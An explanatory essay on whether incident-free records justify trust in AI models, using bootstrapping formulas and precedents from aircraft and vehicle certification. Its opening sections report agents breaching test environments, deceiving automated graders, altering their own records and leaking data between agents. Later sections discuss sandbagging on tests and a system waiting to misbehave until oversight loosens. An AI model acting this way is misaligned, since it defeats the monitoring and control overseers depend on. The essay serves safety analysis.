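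During one of these runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply. A simple count would also have missed this trend. Some of the agents involved in July had trained during the weeks when the message board was in use. The lapses in May and June were a warning of the incident, and they may also have helped cause it by teaching the model what it did later.

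None of this required skilful concealment. The agents tried to deceive the automated graders, and sometimes tried to erase or alter their records, but wrote openly about doing so in their reasoning. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers. This supports the view that present models usually give themselves away, but also shows that this is of little use if nobody reads what they have written or if readers don't see what it means.

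### Anthropic's incidents and the change of rating

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own past tests, where it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July and later described them in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models were taking cybersecurity tests with their safeguards deliberately switched off, and a setup mistake in another company's test environment had given them internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests. This time, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

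In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's next report, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the number of test runs with unintended internet access at 141,006. Three incidents in that many runs is about 1 in 47,000, so someone who read a thousand runs picked at random would have had a 98% chance of finding nothing wrong. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed any of the three incidents before the search. The share that people noticed, d in the earlier formula, was therefore zero, and the absence of reports had not been evidence of anything. Mowshowitz paraphrases the company's claim that it would notice if its models were badly misaligned, and asks whether the company is sure.

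In June, Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations "very low". Its system card for Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) gave the rating as "low" by mistake, and the company corrected it on 25 June. On 14 August it raised the rating to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Anthropic later explained that the change reflected its "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests.

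The August report still applied the continuity argument, both to Mythos 5 and to Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model that had not been released. The step up to Model 2 was smaller than the one to Mythos Preview, so whether the models resembled their predecessors was no longer the main worry. The report's central claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine the methods people use to check on them. Anthropic acknowledged that if this claim was wrong, many of its other claims would fail too.

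According to Mowshowitz, the company's argument about its main risks still supported a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain of the argument. This was reasonable, because an incident of a kind that an argument does not cover may be a good reason to trust the argument less, even if every step of it still holds.

Mowshowitz agrees that strong covert capabilities are unlikely for now, but doubts some of the evidence. Much of it comes from tests in which models were bad at hiding their reasoning or actions. A model that was good at hiding might recognise such a test and do badly on purpose, so poor results are less reassuring about the more worrying models. Mowshowitz also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not.

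Other disclosures in the August report bear on how well the company knew its own record. Some agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. In parts of training, grading had affected the models' written reasoning, which may teach a model to produce reasoning that looks good whether or not it is honest. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a separate lapse, in protections against misuse by people. From May 2025 until April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with the company's contractors. In February, Anthropic had listed those filters among its protections. An assessor who took the incident-free months as evidence about a model with its filters on would have been wrong about the conditions under which the model ran in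 those conversations.

### A failed record, or a record of something else?

One interpretation of the break-in in the summer of 2026 is that the record failed as evidence of control. People had already used AI agents for a vast amount of work without a break-in like it, and anyone who relied on that history would have been badly surprised. The problem extended beyond one odd prototype, since GPT-5.6 Sol took part and Anthropic's models had done similar things in other tests.

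The other reading is that the main model had no record that could have failed, because nobody had used it outside OpenAI. It was running with its safeguards off, on tasks that were sometimes impossible, for longer than any customer could have requested, and in contact with hundreds of other agents. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks the systems around it, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the company's ordinary product. A thousand incident-free uses of the product limit its failure probability to 0.3%, but if the reduction is exactly a hundredfold, they are compatible with a rate of 30% in the tests.

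The second reading better describes the value of the products' record. That record was evidence about released models with their safeguards on, and the incidents are only weak evidence against it. Anthropic's narrower conclusion also still holds, because the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and their behaviour does not suggest that they had dangerous long-term goals. But a model can break into another company's systems without having a hidden goal, so even if the continuity argument is sound, it does not show that the people responsible are in control.

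The second reading is less of a defence of how the companies ran their tests. When they switched off the safeguards, they relied on the closed environment to contain the models. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. That understanding must have come largely from weaker models, so OpenAI was in effect trusting the environment because no earlier model had escaped it.

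OpenAI also had a short record from conditions that closely matched those in July. In May and June, its agents had worked in the same research environment, with the same shared service, and had repeatedly tried to get out. If the people who saw parts of this record had put them together, it would have been a better guide to what happened in July than any number of trouble-free conversations.

These incidents most weaken the continuity argument's premise that people would have noticed. OpenAI's staff saw signs for two months without understanding them, and Anthropic's staff saw none until they went looking. Yet the actions were blatant, and the models made little effort to hide them from people. In the first column of the illustrative table, lowering the chance of noticing from 90% to 50% raises the probability of a dangerous goal from 1.5% to 5.5%, even though the models and their record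 are the same.

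## How can trust be extended in steps as a record grows?

A new system has no record until somebody uses it, so people usually start small. A zoo lets a new keeper feed the tiger only through a barrier at first, and a car company puts a few driverless cars on the road before it builds thousands. If nothing goes wrong, they allow somewhat more. If the system does not change, an assessor can calculate how much more the record justifies.

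### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how to extend trust in steps for driverless vehicles. "Bootstrapping" means that a little confidence justifies a little use, and if that use goes well, it justifies more. They ask how likely a fleet is to get through a limited period, such as the next year, without an incident, rather than trying to show that a vehicle's failure probability is below some tiny bound.

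Some of the confidence has to exist before the first trip. Suppose engineers' checks give the assessor a probability P that the system has no fault that could cause an incident. If it does have one, it fails with an unknown probability q on each use. After n clean uses, the chance that the next m will also be clean is:

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The numerator is the probability of the record so far and the next stretch together, and the denominator is the probability of the record so far. As usual in conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor uses the value of q that makes the answer lowest.

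If P = 92%, the record is 1,000 clean trips and the plan is for 5,000 more, the worst value of q is about 1 in 2,700. A vehicle that bad has a 69% chance of completing the first 1,000 trips without an incident, so the record is weak evidence against it. Its chance of completing the next 5,000 without an incident is only 16%. The formula gives (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.11) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69), or 95%.

The next table applies the figures in Bishop and colleagues to a record of 1,000 trips.

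| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Further trips supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 200 |
| 72% | 500 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 |
| 92% | 5,000 |

An assessor who starts at 92% can multiply the total number of trips by six at each step, going from 1,000 to 36,000 in two steps. An assessor who starts at 50% can increase it by only a fifth at each step and needs 13 steps to get from 1,000 to more than 10,000.

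An expansion made in small steps can still be risky overall. Each of those 13 steps has at least a 95% chance of going well if the earlier ones did, but the formula gives the same assessor only 60% confidence of getting from 1,000 trips to 10,000 without an incident. Steps help because people can stop after the first incident, while the fleet is still small.

Before there is any record, the worst value of q is 1 and the formula gives P. The first step therefore depends entirely on prior evidence, which is a good reason to start where an incident would do little harm.

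A growing fleet uses up its allowance quickly. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years without an incident. Those 120 vehicle-months support another 600 at P = 92%. Five vehicles would take ten years to use up the 600, but a fleet growing by ten vehicles a month would do so in about ten months. If the company instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the margin never falls below about 15 months.

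The method works best for systems that do a simple job in a controlled place, such as a self-moving crane in a factory. Nobody can be confident that a car for public roads is free of faults, so the assessor can instead claim that its failure probability is too low to matter over the next period, but this works only while the periods are short. One incident destroys the confidence completely. A software update creates a successor, and φ limits how much the old record counts for it. The same limit applies when the conditions change. In the winter and summer example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, an assessor with 200 clean summer scenarios gained about 5 percentage points of confidence from 1,000 clean winter ones, and more winter driving would have added little.

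### Certifying an airliner for six months at a time

Aircraft regulators may already reason in this way without saying so. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014), the rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the entire life of an aircraft type, which may be 100 million to a billion flights, but there might be only 1,000 test flights before approval. Most of the other evidence about the software comes from examining its requirements and code, which can reveal faults but cannot measure how often the software fails.

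They explain that these examinations provide P, the confidence that the software has no dangerous fault. The test flights then need to support only the first six months of service, with a small fleet. Those six months support the next six with a larger fleet, and so on.

Suppose the examinations justify 90% confidence. According to the table, 1,000 clean test flights support 3,000 more, so the total could quadruple every six months. It would pass 100 million flights within four and a half years. A real fleet grows much more slowly than this after its early years, so each new period adds few flights compared with the existing record.

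Rushby and colleagues call this the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in some industries. It was still a hypothesis when they published it, and they proposed asking certifiers whether it was plausible. They also needed realistic values for P, which they thought they might get by asking how many of 100 programs that had passed a given set of checks would ever fail.

### Long flights on two engines

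Regulators have extended the range of twin-engine airliners in explicit steps. American rules restricted them to routes within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at one-engine flying speed. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 to permit flights between the United States and Europe, and 180 minutes in 1988. The 2007 rule allows still longer times in some parts of the world.

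For each limit, the aircraft and its engines must have a low enough rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, normally measured after at least 250,000 engine-hours of service. The last column of the table is that rate multiplied by the length of the diversion, assuming the two engines fail independently.

| Longest diversion to an airport | Highest shutdown rate allowed | Chance that the other engine stops during the diversion |
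|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 in 20,000 engine-hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 1 in 50,000 engine-hours | 1 in 17,000 |
| 240 minutes | 1 in 100,000 engine-hours | 1 in 25,000 |

The allowed rate falls faster than the diversion lengthens, so the risk during a diversion gets smaller at each step. Airlines also have to earn their own approval. Under the guidance in force before 2007, an airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying up to 120 minutes from an airport, and a year at 120 minutes before moving to 180.

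ETOPS allows some failures. An engine type that just meets the limit for 180 minutes will have about five shutdowns in 250,000 hours. Regulators count these near misses, which are common enough to measure, rather than waiting for crashes. They count shutdowns on every flight of that type of aircraft, including flights that stay close to airports, where a shutdown is much less dangerous. An engine works in much the same way whether the nearest runway is ten minutes or three hours away, so each step that lets aircraft fly farther from airports makes a shutdown more dangerous but barely changes its probability. Evidence from the safer flights therefore applies to the riskier ones.

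Still, 250,000 hours is a short record. Engines with a true rate of 1 in 50,000 would have a 12% chance of no more than two shutdowns in that time, and so appear to meet the 240-minute limit. The FAA therefore also examines the causes of shutdowns and requires corrections. Chance can also make a good airline look bad. If an airline flies ten of the aircraft for ten hours a day each, a single shutdown puts it above the strictest limit for a whole year. The agency does not withdraw an approval for a high rate alone, but it may shorten the permitted diversion time if the shutdowns share a cause in how the airline operates.

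Engine records also provide little evidence about failures that affect both engines. In August 2001 a twin-engine airliner landed without power at an airport in the eastern Atlantic after a fuel leak the crew had not known about. The 2007 rule requires new designs to warn the crew about low fuel while they can still reach an airport.

Some operators and manufacturers of aircraft with three or four engines objected to the new rule, arguing that 35 years of experience showed these aircraft did not need it. The FAA replied that operating conditions had changed. Airlines were flying over more remote regions, while the US military had abandoned diversion airports such as Adak and Wake Island. The agency also cited a Boeing study of a four-engine aircraft with normal fuel reserves on a 16-hour flight. If the cabin lost pressure between about 7 and 12.5 hours into the flight, the aircraft would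 have to descend to 10,000 feet, where it would not have enough fuel to reach either end of the route. The 35-year record was weak evidence about this hazard, because earlier routes had mostly stayed within reasonable reach of an airport.

ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while engine shutdown rates fell by more than half. The FAA attributes the improvement to better designs and to the maintenance that manufacturers and airlines did to stay below the limits. The scheme therefore helped make engines more reliable as well as measuring their reliability.

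### How the Boeing 777 started without a record

The FAA introduced a method called early ETOPS, which let the Boeing 777 begin ETOPS flights without first accumulating 250,000 engine-hours. The method replaced the service record with other evidence. A manufacturer has to show that the new aircraft does not have the design flaws of earlier ones, consider how the longest flights and diversions would affect each system, and carry out rigorous tests on the ground and in the air. It also has to find and fix problems before certification and in early service.

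Unlike a proven-in-use argument, which relies on a predecessor's successes, this method uses the predecessor's failures. A past failure often has a known cause, which gives engineers something more specific to check for in the new design than a thousand uneventful flights would.

CustomsMobile's copy of the rules in force in 2026, *Appendix K to Part 25*, lists the tests a new twin-engine aircraft needs under this method. Engineers test a complete engine, then take it apart and inspect it for wear. They fly the longest permitted diversions on one engine, and several times leave the aircraft in humid and bad weather before a long flight. If the aircraft needs an auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, they run one through 3,000 cycles and then take it apart.

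There is also a middle route, in which a manufacturer with 15,000 engine-hours of service can omit most of the demonstration flights but must still fly a shorter test. Those hours are only 6% of the usual record, so in effect the regulators accept tests in place of the other 94%.

### Releasing AI models in stages

AI developers also extend access in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview first to its staff and then to a few partners. Developers' safety frameworks generally call for new tests when a model becomes more capable, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that poor test results can stop a release. These tests serve the same role as early ETOPS approval, and the staged release then builds a service record.

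The evidence is weaker for models than for engines because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Developers could count near misses, such as attempts to get around a restriction, but only if people or reliable monitors read the logs. They would also need a rule for what to do when the rate of near misses rises. In the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw several attempts to get around restrictions, and the tests continued.

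A wider release changes the kind of use as well as the amount. A million incident-free programming tasks for a company's staff may support several million more like them. They are much weaker evidence about what will happen when strangers try to misuse the model, or when it can send emails and spend money. The bootstrapping formula covers only more use of the same kind, so developers can make more use of a record by changing one thing at a time. They could let the number of users grow while the model's permissions stay fixed, and test new permissions with a few users first.

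### Handing over longer tasks

For AI systems, the length of unsupervised tasks could play the same role as minutes from an airport. Developers can also give an AI system more freedom in some kinds of work than in others. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that relying fully on AI systems for some tasks, while keeping control of the rest, will probably be important well before people rely on them for everything.

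Under one proposal in AI safety research, developers would eventually hand over the safety research itself to AI systems, once those systems were at least as capable and trustworthy as the people they replaced. The standard is human performance because human supervisors also make mistakes and leak secrets. Each system would help build and check a successor for projects twice as long. Starting from three-month projects, seven doublings would reach 32 years.

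A newly trained model has no record on projects that last for years, so the proposal needs a substitute for one, much as the 777 did. Developers could leave two recent years of research out of a model's training data, ask it to continue from that point, and compare its results with what people discovered. This would be expensive, and it would test the model's ability more directly than its honesty.

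The hope is that each step would be small enough for the systems to notice and repair any drift in their successors before the next step, but it is not known whether they would.

Critics doubt that several workers with three months each can judge work that took one worker six months, because some problems need long, unbroken thought. They also ask what developers would do if a check revealed that a system planned to behave well only until the handover. Training against that check might only hide the plan, so supporters suggest keeping a separate detection method out of training and using it to test whether the plan is gone.

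### Where steps fail

Suppose an AI agent has a clean record on tasks of up to an hour, and its developer now allows eight-hour tasks. If disabling the monitoring takes three hours of work, the agent could not have done it in any of the tasks on record. Raising the limit to two hours and then four would narrow down where this capability threshold lies, but it would make the agent safer only if the first misbehaviour past the threshold were visible and limited.

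Extending trust in steps also depends on people being able to stop after the first incident. An assessor who is only 60% confident about a whole expansion may reasonably begin it if an incident would mean a dented delivery robot. If the first incident could kill thousands of people, stopping afterwards would not prevent those deaths.

The calculation is also misleading for a system that behaves well until the last step. Suppose an assessor is 92% confident that an AI system is sound and sees an 8% chance that it is waiting to misbehave until the final extension of its freedom. If that extension is as long as the whole record so far, the bootstrapping formula gives at least 98% confidence that the extension will go well. The correct figure is still 92%, because a waiting system would have passed every earlier step as reliably as a sound one. The formula wrongly assumes that a faulty system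 has the same chance of failing on every use. Adding more steps of the same kind would not reduce this risk, but developers can reduce it by keeping monitoring and limits in place at each step, so that no step offers an obvious opportunity to misbehave.

### How the stakes change the decision

Even careful safety arguments are sometimes wrong, and this possibility can account for most of the risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor who is 99% confident that a new aircraft's chance of a catastrophic failure is at most 1 in a billion per flight. If the argument for this is wrong, the chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The upper limit on the risk of the next flight is then:

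0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/100,000

This is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. A stronger claim of 1 in a trillion, held with the same confidence, would make almost no difference. Clean flights lower the limit slowly. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 80% confident that the chance of an accident is at most 1 in 100,000, and needs 1,000 clean flights before the limit falls to 1 in 10,000.

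Whether 1 in 100,000 is acceptable depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose an AI agent does tasks worth $1 each to its user. The *expected loss* on a task is the probability of a failure multiplied by the cost of that failure, and a task is worth doing only if its expected loss is below $1. The last column uses the rule of three.

| Cost of a failure | Expected loss per task at 1 in 100,000 | Failure probability at which the expected loss is $1 | Clean tasks needed to show this at 95% confidence |
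|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 cent | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| $1 million | $10 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| $10 billion | $100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |

At the same failure probability, the task is well worth the risk in the top row and nowhere near worth it in the bottom row. A developer could test the agent on 3,000 tasks in a short trial, but running 30 billion tasks would itself be a mass release. For the largest losses, limiting the damage a failure can do is therefore usually more practical than waiting for a longer record. For example, an agent that works on a copy of a company's data cannot destroy the original.

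The calculation also treats one loss of $10 billion as equal to ten million losses of $1,000, although people can learn from the small losses and stop long before the ten millionth. The dollar value of a permanent harm, such as many deaths or a lasting loss of control, leaves out the lost chance to correct the mistake.

### The cost of waiting

Caution can also do harm, because people keep using whatever the new system would have replaced. If driverless cars could do a tenth of American driving at half the human death rate, each year of delay would mean about 1,600 more deaths, at the 2013 level of road deaths. If they were twice as dangerous as human drivers, deaths in that tenth of traffic would rise from about 9 a day to 18, and a week of full use would be enough to reveal the increase. A limited trial would take longer to reveal it but put fewer people at risk. Gradual release works well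 when harms are frequent and limited, as they are here, even if the assessor is far from certain.

Some evidence about a model's safety comes only from using it. Bishop and colleagues describe gradual deployment as the only sure way to gather evidence that a system is safe enough. The most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview, for instance, emerged only in internal use. A developer that keeps a model out of use may avoid such incidents, but it will learn less about the model.

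Waiting adds evidence only if someone uses the time to test or study the system. A car that spends a year in a garage adds no driving to its record. A required amount of experience is therefore usually a better condition for the next step than a fixed delay. Under the FAA's older guidance, for example, the agency could shorten an airline's required year of service or accept equivalent experience instead, but the airline still had to complete at least one validation flight before approval.
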